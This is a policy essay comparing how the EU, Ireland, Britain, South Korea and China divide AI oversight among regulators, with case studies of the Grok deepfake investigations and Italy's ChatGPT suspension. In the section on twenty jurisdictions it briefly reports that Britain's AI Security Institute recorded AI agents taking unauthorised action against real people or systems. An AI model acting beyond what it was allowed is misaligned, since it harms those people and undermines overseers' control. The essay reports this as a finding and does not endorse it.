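Unlike Congress, the European Union has passed a binding law that covers AI in general. The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, credit and policing. It also makes companies disclose chatbots and deepfakes, and puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The EU relies on its 27 member states for most of the enforcement, so the law has no single regulator.

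### Who enforces the EU's AI Act?

| Body | What it does under the Act |
|---|---|
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them |
| National market surveillance authorities | Supervise most other AI systems, including high-risk ones |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Supervises the EU's own institutions |
| Fundamental rights bodies, such as equality commissions | Obtain documents about high-risk systems to help enforce their own laws |
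| Notified bodies | Test certain high-risk systems before sale |

The term "market surveillance authority" comes from product safety law, under which such authorities check toys and machinery. Member states may create a new agency for AI, as Spain did, or give the work to existing bodies. Germany's draft law makes the country's telecoms and energy regulator the main authority but allows for many others, according to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. The Act generally makes national data protection authorities the supervisors of high-risk AI in policing and border control.

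Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A European Parliament briefing from March 2026 found that the Commission's official list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to Shadow AI Watch's *EU AI Act enforcement member states behind schedule 2026* (2026). CMS's figure of about 2,000 authorities is compatible with this, because a country can have many authorities without having told the Commission which one is its contact point. Bertuzzi's *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (2026), also from March, reported that officials saw a risk of inconsistent enforcement and no quick solution.

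### What the 2026 amendments changed

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a week before they took effect. High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The regulation's main reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

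Other parts of the Act went ahead. Since 2 August 2026, authorities have been able to enforce the bans, most of the transparency duties and certain rules on general-purpose models, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive power to supervise most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The original Act covered systems from the same provider as the model. The new wording also covers systems from other companies in the same group, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by moving an app into a subsidiary. An unrelated start-up that builds an app on the same model still answers to national authorities.

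If a national authority suspects a violation by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to investigate. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't. This deals with the free-riding problem, because everyone knows who is responsible for the case. But a national authority cannot take over if the AI Office is slow or short of staff. The amendments entitle the office to "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so they don't guarantee it any particular sum.

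### Ireland's many authorities

Ireland matters more to AI oversight than its size suggests, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. It chose what its government calls a distributed model. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026) lists 15 competent authorities, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, and the regulators of railways, utilities and medicines. It also lists nine fundamental rights bodies, two of which are among the 15 competent authorities, so 22 bodies have some role under the Act.

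A new AI Office of Ireland (separate from the Commission's AI Office) coordinates them. Under the Irish parliament's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, passed in July, the office is to "coordinate", "facilitate" and "encourage". McCann FitzGerald overstates these powers by calling the office the effective "AI regulator" of Ireland. The market surveillance authorities appoint the inspectors, who can enter premises, demand records and order a company to withdraw a product. An order to stop a banned practice or a dangerous product can take effect immediately, even if the company appeals.

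The office has more influence over fines. When an inspector at one of the sectoral regulators thinks a company has broken the AI Act, the case goes through several steps:

1. The inspector notifies the company and considers its reply.
2. With the authority's consent, the inspector refers the case to the AI Office of Ireland, which assigns an independent adjudicator.
3. The adjudicator decides whether the company broke the law and, if so, sets the fine.
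4. The authority has 14 working days to adopt the finding or drop the case.
5. The High Court confirms the fine, unless the company appeals first.

This should make fines more consistent, because adjudicators come from a common pool and must consider relevant earlier findings that the High Court has confirmed. It does much less to make the earlier stages consistent, because each authority still decides whom to inspect and which cases to refer. Banks' ratings varied with the examiner even when all examiners used the same scale, so a common procedure for fines is unlikely to remove the differences between a railway regulator and a medicines regulator.

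Some authorities use other procedures. The Central Bank has its own system of sanctions, and the competition and consumer regulator works under an amended version of its own statute. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the Act into force on 31 July but held back two entries in the list of authorities that use the adjudicators. In the bill as published, those entries were the media regulator and the Data Protection Commission. They should be the same in the Act, since Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) reports that parliament made no amendments. Two of the regulators that deal most with large technology companies therefore could not at first use the new procedure for imposing fines.

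Parliament passed all 139 sections of the Act in about a month. The government said in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) that further legislation would follow in the autumn, partly because the EU had just changed the AI Act.

### One credit-scoring system and its regulators

If an Irish bank uses AI to score people who apply for loans, the EU's AI Act classes that use as high-risk, and other laws also apply.

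| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Risk management, suitable data, "appropriate" accuracy, human oversight | Central Bank |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A legal basis for using personal data, and safeguards for automated decisions | Data Protection Commission |
| Consumer credit law | A proper check that the borrower can repay | Central Bank |
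| Bank capital rules | Sound models, if the scores help set the bank's capital | European Central Bank for the largest banks, Central Bank for others |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Control over technology failures and suppliers | The bank's financial supervisors |
| Equality law | No unlawful discrimination between applicants | Workplace Relations Commission, which hears complaints despite its name |

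A rejected applicant can also complain to the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman, and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission can look into discrimination. That makes up to six public bodies, not counting the European Commission's AI Office.

The EU tried to limit the overlap by making financial supervisors responsible for banks' high-risk AI, unless a member state chooses another authority. The Central Bank can therefore examine the scoring system under the AI Act and banking law together. It knows the bank well, but it may care more about whether the scores predict repayment than about how they treat applicants.

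It also matters who made the system, because the Act regulates makers and users separately.

| Who made the scoring system | Who supervises the maker under the AI Act | Who supervises the bank's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank itself | Central Bank | Central Bank |
| A company that also developed the underlying general-purpose model | The Commission's AI Office | Central Bank |
| A software company using another developer's model | A national authority, with the AI Office supervising the model's developer | Central Bank |

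If the scores are unfair to recent immigrants, the fault might lie in the model, the software company's changes to it or the bank's threshold for a loan. In the last row of the table, a different supervisor could be responsible for each of these, and none would necessarily have all the evidence.

The bank must also explain its decisions under more than one law. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on the score. Consumer credit law gives borrowers a right to an explanation and to human review. The AI Act also provides a right to an explanation, but only where other EU law doesn't already do so. This limit is a simple way to prevent duplication, and lawmakers could use it more often.

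Data protection and fairness can conflict. A bank may need data on ethnicity to find out whether its system discriminates, but the GDPR strictly protects such data. The 2026 amendments let banks and other users of high-risk AI process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and under several conditions. The Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission could still disagree about what is necessary.

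The equality commission faces a different difficulty, because the amended AI Act tells it to ask the market surveillance authority for the documents that the Act makes companies keep. The authority must respond "without undue delay". The FDIC similarly depended on the Office of Thrift Supervision for access to Washington Mutual's records, with poor results. European lawmakers seem to have seen the danger, since the two authorities must cooperate and the equality commission keeps any power it already has to demand information directly from the bank.

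### What is "appropriate" accuracy?

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but gives no figure. A single figure would make little sense, because an error rate that is tolerable in sorting job applications could be disastrous in a medical device. Even for credit scores, a bank has to decide which errors matter, because a system may be right about most applicants and still be badly wrong about young people with short credit histories.

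Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, authorities must presume that a system which meets it also meets the matching requirement in the Act. Companies may prove compliance another way, but most will probably find it easier to follow the standard. The legal term remains what lawyers call a standard, while the technical standard gives firms something closer to a rule. The technical standard may still leave firms plenty of judgement. For instance, it may require them to choose and justify a measure of accuracy without setting a minimum score.

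The organisations missed the first deadline for these standards, April 2025. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are also late. The Act required them by February 2026, but they were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. The final guidelines on transparency came out on 20 July 2026, only 13 days before most of the transparency duties took effect. Guidance on how the Act fits together with product safety law is due by August 2027.

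Postponing the high-risk requirements was a reasonable response. If they had applied in August 2026, a firm could have been fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for missing an accuracy level that nobody had described. In Calfee and Craswell's model, such a wide range of possible standards can lead firms to take far too much care or almost none.

The delay will also matter after the 16 months end, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid large improvements. This resembles the rush of requests for wetland decisions while a narrow definition applied. AI companies revise their products often, so many will lose the exemption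 anyway, but "significant" is another term that somebody will have to interpret.

Lawmakers also added new vague terms in 2026. The amendments ban AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. If a system was not designed to make such images but foreseeably can, its provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, which is still a matter of judgement. The vagueness looks deliberate, because the preamble cites the phrase "reasonable and adequate" as a reason the ban does not restrict free expression too much. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so authorities have barely begun to apply the ban.

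### Britain relies on the regulators it has

Britain has no general AI statute. In 2023 the government published five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to challenge a decision, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. It considered a legal duty for regulators to take account of the principles but did not create one. The regulators' mandates therefore stayed as they were, and each regulator interprets a principle such as "fairness" within the limits of its own statute.

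In Britain, the credit-scoring bank deals with two financial regulators, one for its soundness and one for its conduct, along with the data protection regulator and the equality commission. Britain has no separate AI law, which avoids some duplication. The financial regulators rely on broad duties they place on firms, such as the duty to "act to deliver good outcomes" for retail customers. Several regulators of digital markets coordinate through a voluntary forum.

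This approach works best for the firms that regulators already supervise. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds that British rules on online platforms, data protection and finance all assume that a regulated firm understands its own tools and can control them. That assumption fails when a bank buys an AI agent that chooses its own way to reach a goal. The bank may never hear of weaknesses that the developer knows about, and the developer does not know how the bank will use the model. *The Mills Review* (2026), published by the financial conduct regulator, acknowledges that it may become hard to identify who is responsible.

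Reed and colleagues want regulation to reach further up the supply chain, to developers and the companies that adapt their models. Financial regulators can already oversee a supplier under a scheme that began in 2025, but only if the Treasury decides that the supplier's failure could threaten the financial system. The scheme would therefore not cover a small company whose scores are unfair.

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests these models, mostly with their developers' agreement, and has no power to stop a release. As in the United States, existing regulators find it hardest to reach the companies that develop the most capable systems.

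### South Korea's "high-impact" AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it covers the whole economy, but a single ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT, is largely in charge of it. The ministry also has a duty to promote the AI industry, which may tempt it to be lenient. The penalties are mild. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

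The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and loan screening. Companies must manage these systems' risks, provide for human oversight and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. The word "significantly" is vague, though the list of fields is fairly precise. A company that is unsure whether its system qualifies can ask the ministry to confirm, much as an American landowner can ask the Army Corps about a wetland.

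A Korean bank's credit-scoring system would probably count as high-impact under the Basic Act. The financial regulator and the Personal Information Protection Commission would also have power over it under older laws that give people rights when a computer assesses them. The Basic Act reduces duplication by counting some steps companies take under other laws as compliance with its own requirements.

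Korean agencies have fought over technology before. In 2020 and 2021 the Fair Trade Commission and the communications regulator backed rival bills on online platforms, and neither became law. In March 2025 the Commission announced fines of about 114 billion won against three mobile carriers for coordinating to keep their shares of switching customers stable. The carriers said they had followed the communications regulator's guidance on phone subsidies, and that regulator had defended them. The Commission thought the coordination went beyond the guidance. If it was right, the carriers had no excuse, but the case still shows that one agency's approval may not protect AI companies from another.

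The Basic Act's lenient start has probably postponed such conflicts. An agency with a stronger law of its own has little reason to defer to a ministry that can fine a company only $20,000.

### China's joint rules and campaigns

China has no general AI statute either. Its agencies issue rules for particular kinds of AI, usually jointly. Seven bodies signed the 2023 rules on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, was listed first, and the others included the ministries responsible for industry, education, science and the police.

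These rules tell each agency to supervise generative AI within its own remit, without saying where that remit ends. The CAC leads in practice because it runs the registration system. A company must pass a security assessment and register if it offers a service to the public that could influence opinion or "mobilise" society, and 346 generative AI services had been registered by the end of March 2025. The CAC also shares its staff and leadership with a Communist Party body that sets internet policy, which gives it a standing that ordinary ministries lack. It is therefore clearer to a Chinese company than to an Irish one which authority matters most.

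It may be less sure when that authority will act, because the CAC does much of its enforcement in campaigns. On 30 April 2025 it announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase covered AI products, such as unregistered services, apps that "undress" people in photographs, and tools that clone voices without permission. The second covered uses of AI, such as spreading rumours and impersonating others. In June the CAC reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and 3,700 accounts.

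The campaigns continued into 2026. The broadcasting regulator, another signatory of the 2023 rules, ran its own campaign throughout January against AI-altered versions of classic television dramas. In February the CAC said it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts for AI-generated content that lacked the labels China has required since September 2025.

These campaigns differ from the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020. The CAC announced the targets and length of the 2025 campaign in advance, and it was enforcing recent rules rather than ones it had ignored for a decade. Companies can also expect more campaigns, since the CAC runs several every year on different subjects. However, the official figures count only what officials removed or punished, not the similar products and accounts they left alone, so nobody outside the agencies can tell whether they treated similar cases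 the same way.

### Twenty countries without a frontier developer

The EU, Britain and South Korea have to regulate powerful models that companies mostly build elsewhere. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied jurisdictions in this position, counting the EU as one. They read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, and recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing serious risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. They also recorded where they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had none.

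Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions were in strategies and guidance, where a mistake matters least. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

The division of powers among agencies was just as uneven. Four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and these mandates mostly covered companies the bodies already regulated, such as banks and online platforms. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. So the agencies that can punish a company are generally not the ones set up to understand the most capable models.

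A financial regulator with an old, broad statute may do more about an unfair credit score than a new AI office with a precise one. Counting provisions also gives a strict duty the same weight as a minor one. These objections do less to weaken the finding about evaluators. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 incidents, over ten rounds of testing, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or systems. The institute could publish what it had seen and warn the developers, but it could not order them to fix anything.

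## What happens when several authorities pursue the same AI product?

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a picture with a short instruction, and the altered image would appear publicly on X. Some of the people pictured were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a campaign group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Within about seven weeks, authorities in several countries had opened cases over the same conduct.

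### Who investigated Grok?

On 2 January 2026, Paris prosecutors added the Grok images to their existing investigation of X over its algorithms, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The main cases that followed rest on different laws.

| Opened in 2026 | Authority | Law | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | Whether X's risk assessment was "suitable and sufficient" and its safety measures "proportionate" |
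| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Whether X "diligently" assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok |
| 3 February | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator | UK data protection law | Whether X and Grok's developer, xAI, used personal data "lawfully, fairly and transparently" |
| 16 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Whether X had a legal basis for using people's data and designed the feature to protect them |
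| 23 November | Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | Whether the companies harmed or misled consumers |

California's Department of Justice also investigated, as Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* mentions, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January.

Despite these cases, British law had a gap. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act covers material that users share with each other, search results and pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate images posted on X, but not how the separate Grok app created illegal images. The same day, the ICO (2026) opened a case against both X and xAI that covered Grok's development as well as its use. Under a different law, the ICO could investigate conduct that Ofcom could not, but only where Grok had used a real person's data.

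### Did anyone wait for another authority?

Most authorities did not wait for another to act. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later, without waiting for the Commission. The free-riding that theorists predict is less likely when each authority enforces its own law and gets the credit for its own case. Public anger over the images also made it risky to do nothing.

The exception was Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. X runs its European service through an Irish company, but the regulator pointed out in a statement that the DSA makes the Commission responsible for how very large platforms manage risks. When the Commission opened its case, the Irish regulator lost its own DSA powers over the suspected violations. It could still have used Ireland's Online Safety Code, which its chairman had said gave it stronger powers to demand information than the DSA did.

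Ireland's media regulator decided not to investigate X, saying the EU's Digital Services Act was the most effective way to deal with the problem. The Irish Examiner's *Media watchdog asked to explain 'unacceptable' decision not to investigate X* quotes Senator Lynn Ruane's objection that an Irish case would not have interfered with the European one. The decision probably avoided some duplicated work, but it also left the stronger information powers unused and made Ireland depend on how quickly the European Commission acted.

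### What X changed, and when

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. By 15 January it had told Ofcom (2026) that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. On 20 January it assured the Irish authorities that it had switched the function off "globally".

That seems to have been untrue or at least incomplete. Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament, told a committee the following week that the function still worked in other countries and for Irish users who connected through another EU country. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

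X announced its main restrictions within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, before the Commission, the ICO or the Data Protection Commission had opened a case. The restrictions cannot be credited to any one authority, because X also faced blocks in Asia and criticism from politicians and the public. The later cases can still lead to penalties for X or establish whether its measures work. Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March using accounts they controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert.

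Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes a smaller but clearer success. Ofcom found that some pornography on X remained visible to users who had not proved they were adults. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. In October Ofcom dropped that part of its case to concentrate on illegal content, without deciding whether X had broken the law. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, so Ofcom had found a problem it was not looking for.

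### Eleven months without a ruling

By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced a finding against X over the images. Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision by its October update, and Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December.

The French case had gone further procedurally. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), investigating judges took charge in May, and prosecutors asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive and three companies under formal investigation. Formal investigation is a step towards a possible trial and involves no finding of guilt.

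The DSA case could take much longer. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and published its preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the same pace, it would publish preliminary findings on Grok in the second half of 2028. It can impose interim measures sooner if X does not make meaningful changes, according to its announcement, carried by IT-Online.

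It is therefore too early to know whether the authorities will judge X consistently. They agreed that the images justified an investigation, but even opposite results might be consistent, because X could have assessed its risks well enough for Ofcom and still have used people's photographs unlawfully. A better test would be two authorities applying the same law to the same facts, as happened with ChatGPT.

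### Could X have seen this coming?

Existing law already covered most of the conduct at issue. Child sexual abuse images were plainly illegal, and Britain's duties on illegal content had applied to platforms since March 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *CnaM 'engaging with EU' on Grok concerns* (2026) reports that Ireland's minister for AI said on 8 January that the images of children broke both Irish and EU law. The British case was not a discretionary crackdown in the sense used earlier, because Ofcom's powers were new and the investigation followed a surge of apparent offences.

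It was less clear whether X's duty to assess risks covered Grok. The DSA requires very large platforms to publish annual reports on the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X's three reports did not assess Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. X might argue that a chatbot from xAI is a separate service, but Vergnolle's reading seems better, since users could summon Grok by replying to a post. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also refers to a duty to submit a separate assessment before adding features that critically affect a platform's risks.

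The American lawsuits use a more familiar argument, since misleading customers about safety has long been illegal for any product. Two states accuse SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, of falsely reassuring users that their data and images would be safe (Attorney General of Virginia, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). They also argue that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

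X gained little from having its European base in Ireland. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which is X's lead authority under the GDPR for the whole EU, opened a large inquiry. Britain, the American states and the French criminal courts do not have to defer to an Irish regulator, and the European Commission runs the DSA case itself. The only visible benefit was that Ireland's media regulator did not open a second case.

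### Italy suspends ChatGPT

De Gregorio and Vicinanza's *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation* distinguishes overlaps that arise from different laws from overlaps among authorities enforcing the same law. The Grok cases are mostly of the first kind. ChatGPT's early treatment in Europe was of the second, because every national data protection authority was enforcing the GDPR.

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, had not properly informed people, and had no way to keep out young children. It also said ChatGPT gave false information about people. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April after adding a clearer privacy notice, an age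 check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

No other EU country suspended ChatGPT. Spain's authority and several in Germany opened inquiries, while Ireland's commissioner, Helen Dixon, warned against rushing into bans that would not stand up. The regulation and the product were the same in each country, so these different responses are fairly strong evidence of inconsistent enforcement. But the authorities disagreed mainly about urgency, and none declared that ChatGPT complied with the GDPR.

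In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force on ChatGPT. Members used a common set of questions for OpenAI, which saved them some work. The task force's report, published in May 2024, offered only preliminary views. It said OpenAI could not excuse breaking the GDPR by claiming that compliance was technically impossible, and thought that warning users about errors was not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy. It left the legality of OpenAI's data collection to investigations still under way.

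The task force gave other authorities a respectable reason to wait, though it is hard to show that any of them waited because of it. Italy went ahead and announced a €15 million fine on 20 December 2024, citing OpenAI's lack of a legal basis, poor transparency, missing age checks and failure to notify it of a data breach. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

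Some of this was easier to foresee than the rest. The GDPR's rule on data breaches generally gives a company 72 hours to report one. But whether a company may train a model on personal data from the web depends largely on whether its "legitimate interests" outweigh those of the people concerned. The European board did not publish an opinion on how to apply this standard to AI models until December 2024, after Italy had decided on its fine. A careful lawyer in 2022 could have told OpenAI to write a better privacy notice, but could not have said whether its training was legal.

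### What OpenAI gained by moving to Ireland

Under the GDPR, a company deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment until 15 February 2024, so any national authority could act alone against it, as Italy's did. Ireland's Data Protection Commission then took the lead. Italy's authority kept its case about OpenAI's earlier conduct and passed the question of any continuing violations to Ireland.

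The move therefore reduced the risk of another sudden national ban but did not protect OpenAI from a fine for what it had already done. It resembles Countrywide's change of charter, which also left the company with fewer supervisors. But OpenAI's case is weak evidence of arbitrage, since technology companies also choose Ireland for its taxes, language and workforce.

European data protection law also limits how much a company can gain from a lenient lead authority. Other national authorities can object to its draft decisions, and the European board can overrule it. In 2021 this process led Ireland to fine WhatsApp €225 million, after it had proposed no more than €50 million. In urgent cases, another authority can impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months. Bank supervisors had no comparable way to intervene after a bank switched to another regulator's charter. However,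 data protection authorities can object only once the lead authority has produced a draft, so their objections do little to reduce delay.

### How AI differs from banks, wetlands and food

Only a few companies develop the most widely used AI models, so a regulator can reach much of the market at once. In October 2026, ten leading AI firms promised to improve their data protection after the ICO asked for evidence, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026). Negotiating with thousands of small banks or tens of thousands of food sites would be much harder. Having so few firms also increases the risk that an authority will depend on those it oversees, as the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on Washington Mutual's fees. A government that hosts one of these developers has a lot to lose if the company leaves.

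Unfairness is also harder to detect when there are so few developers. The bank rotation study could measure a small gap because it had tens of thousands of examinations to compare. If a regulator treats one AI developer more harshly than another, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the regulator is biased or the developers behaved differently. This is less of a problem for businesses that use AI in hiring or lending, because there are enough of them that researchers could still compare how they are treated.

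AI companies also sell the same product in many countries at once. X had to answer to British, French and American authorities in the same year, whereas a landowner with a wetland deals with one Corps district. An AI company therefore gains less from choosing a convenient base than an American bank gains from choosing its charter, unless the countries where the company sells have agreed to follow a lead authority. However, AI regulators can learn more from each other's findings. If one regulator finds that a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, the finding is likely to be useful everywhere, whereas inspectors who find a dirty henhouse in Iowa learn little about one in Ohio.

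A company can withdraw an AI product from one country and keep selling it in the rest, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in Italy. The strictest country therefore need not set the terms for everyone, whereas the strictest authority does when a project needs every authority's approval. Companies can also limit many filters and age checks to one country. Training a separate model for each country is harder, so a strict rule on training data is more likely to affect users elsewhere.

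AI products change much faster than regulators can finish a case. Italy announced its fine more than 20 months after suspending ChatGPT, by which time OpenAI had released several newer models. In *AI and regulatory overlap* (Hodge, 2024), the technology lawyer Christopher Holder says that being investigated by several regulators is nothing new, but that AI can change what it does as its capabilities evolve. He thinks companies need to review it continuously rather than every quarter.

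Fast change strengthens the usual argument for standards, but it also means that rulings do less to make a standard precise over time. A ruling that a habitable flat needs heating stays useful for decades, but a decision in 2028 about how X should have assessed Grok in 2025 may be of little use for the chatbots of 2028. Companies will then remain unsure what the law requires, as in Calfee and Craswell's model. Fast change also makes early pressure more valuable than a final penalty, and early pressure is harder to challenge in court.

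The firms also hold most of the knowledge about how their systems work. A second inspector therefore adds little if both inspectors rely on the same company's reports. X did not assess Grok in its reports to the Commission, so giving them to more authorities would not have revealed the danger. Ofcom's tests with its own accounts are more useful because they do not depend on what X chose to report. Gujarat's results may not carry over well to AI. Inspectors there could target factories they suspected, but because firms hold most of the knowledge, an AI regulator may have little idea which model to suspect.

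Grok is a partial exception, because anyone could see the images on X and recognise them without special expertise. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a model behaving dangerously inside a company's own systems. The company may not have looked closely either. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and Hodge writes that firms can also miss problems when each department assumes another is checking the AI. A regulator that relies on the company's knowledge may then find that nobody there has checked.

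## What reduces the harm: merging agencies, coordinating them or writing clearer law?

The right remedy depends on what is going wrong. A better definition of "unfair" will not help when two agencies fine a lender for the same act. Merging the agencies will not help a lender that cannot tell what "unfair" means, at least until the merged agency explains how it reads the word.

| Problem | Most likely to help | Would do little |
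|---|---|---|
| Each agency waits for another to act | Naming a lead authority | A clearer definition |
| A firm needs several approvals | One application with a shared timetable | A duty to consult yet another agency |
| Firms choose a lenient regulator | Removing the choice, or adding a supervisor no firm can escape | Letting the firm's chosen regulator take the lead |
| Nobody knows what a standard requires | Published rules or a safe harbour | A merger |

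### Merging agencies

In a piece published by SIEPR, Amit Seru argues for consolidating American bank supervision. State and federal agencies both oversee nearly 70% of commercial banks, and the OCC and the FDIC separately examine the same national banks. Seru argues that regulators in such a system act late and blame each other, as they did when Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic failed in 2023. With a single supervisor, banks also couldn't switch to a more lenient one.

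The 2023 failures are weak evidence for a merger. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that Fed supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough, which was a failure within one agency. The rotation study gives Seru better support, although a merged agency would still have to deal with differences between its examiners.

A merger can also remove a useful second check. In the earlier example of two inspectors, a merged agency that cut the second visit as duplication would catch 60% of violations instead of 84%, and one that kept both visits would save little money. Bank ratings likewise became more generous after state and federal supervisors began taking turns.

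Britain put most financial supervision under a single Financial Services Authority, which admitted in 2008 that it had supervised the mortgage lender Northern Rock badly before a run on the bank. In 2013 the government split the authority's work between two regulators. But Canada also had a single federal bank regulator and came through the same financial crisis with no bank failures, so having one regulator does not by itself explain either country's result.

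Freeman and Rossi argue that a merger can move conflicts inside one organisation without resolving them. Their example is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled from existing agencies after the attacks of September 2001. Years later, auditors still found disputes over drug investigations that could duplicate work and endanger officers. But one party to those disputes, the Drug Enforcement Administration, had stayed in the Justice Department. The example therefore supports a slightly different objection, that a merger nearly always leaves some related agency outside and creates a new boundary for the two to dispute.

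Few mergers get through Congress, partly because committees would lose agencies they oversee. In 2008 the Treasury proposed merging the SEC and the CFTC, but Dodd-Frank left them separate. Seru accepts that ending the dual system of state and federal supervision may be impractical, and suggests smaller steps such as a scorecard for each regulator's performance. None of the seven countries whose food safety mergers GAO examined had compared results before and after, so those mergers give legislators little reason to take on a difficult political fight.

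### Making agencies consult each other

Some duties to consult are much stronger than others. American law says the EPA "may consult" other agencies about registering a pesticide, which it could probably do anyway. When the EPA writes pesticide regulations, it must ask the Agriculture Department for comments and publish a reply to any that arrive within 30 days. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has a stricter duty when it licenses hydropower projects. It must adopt other federal agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with its legal duties and publishes its reasons. The strongest duties require another agency's consent, which brings back the delays and vetoes of multiple approvals.

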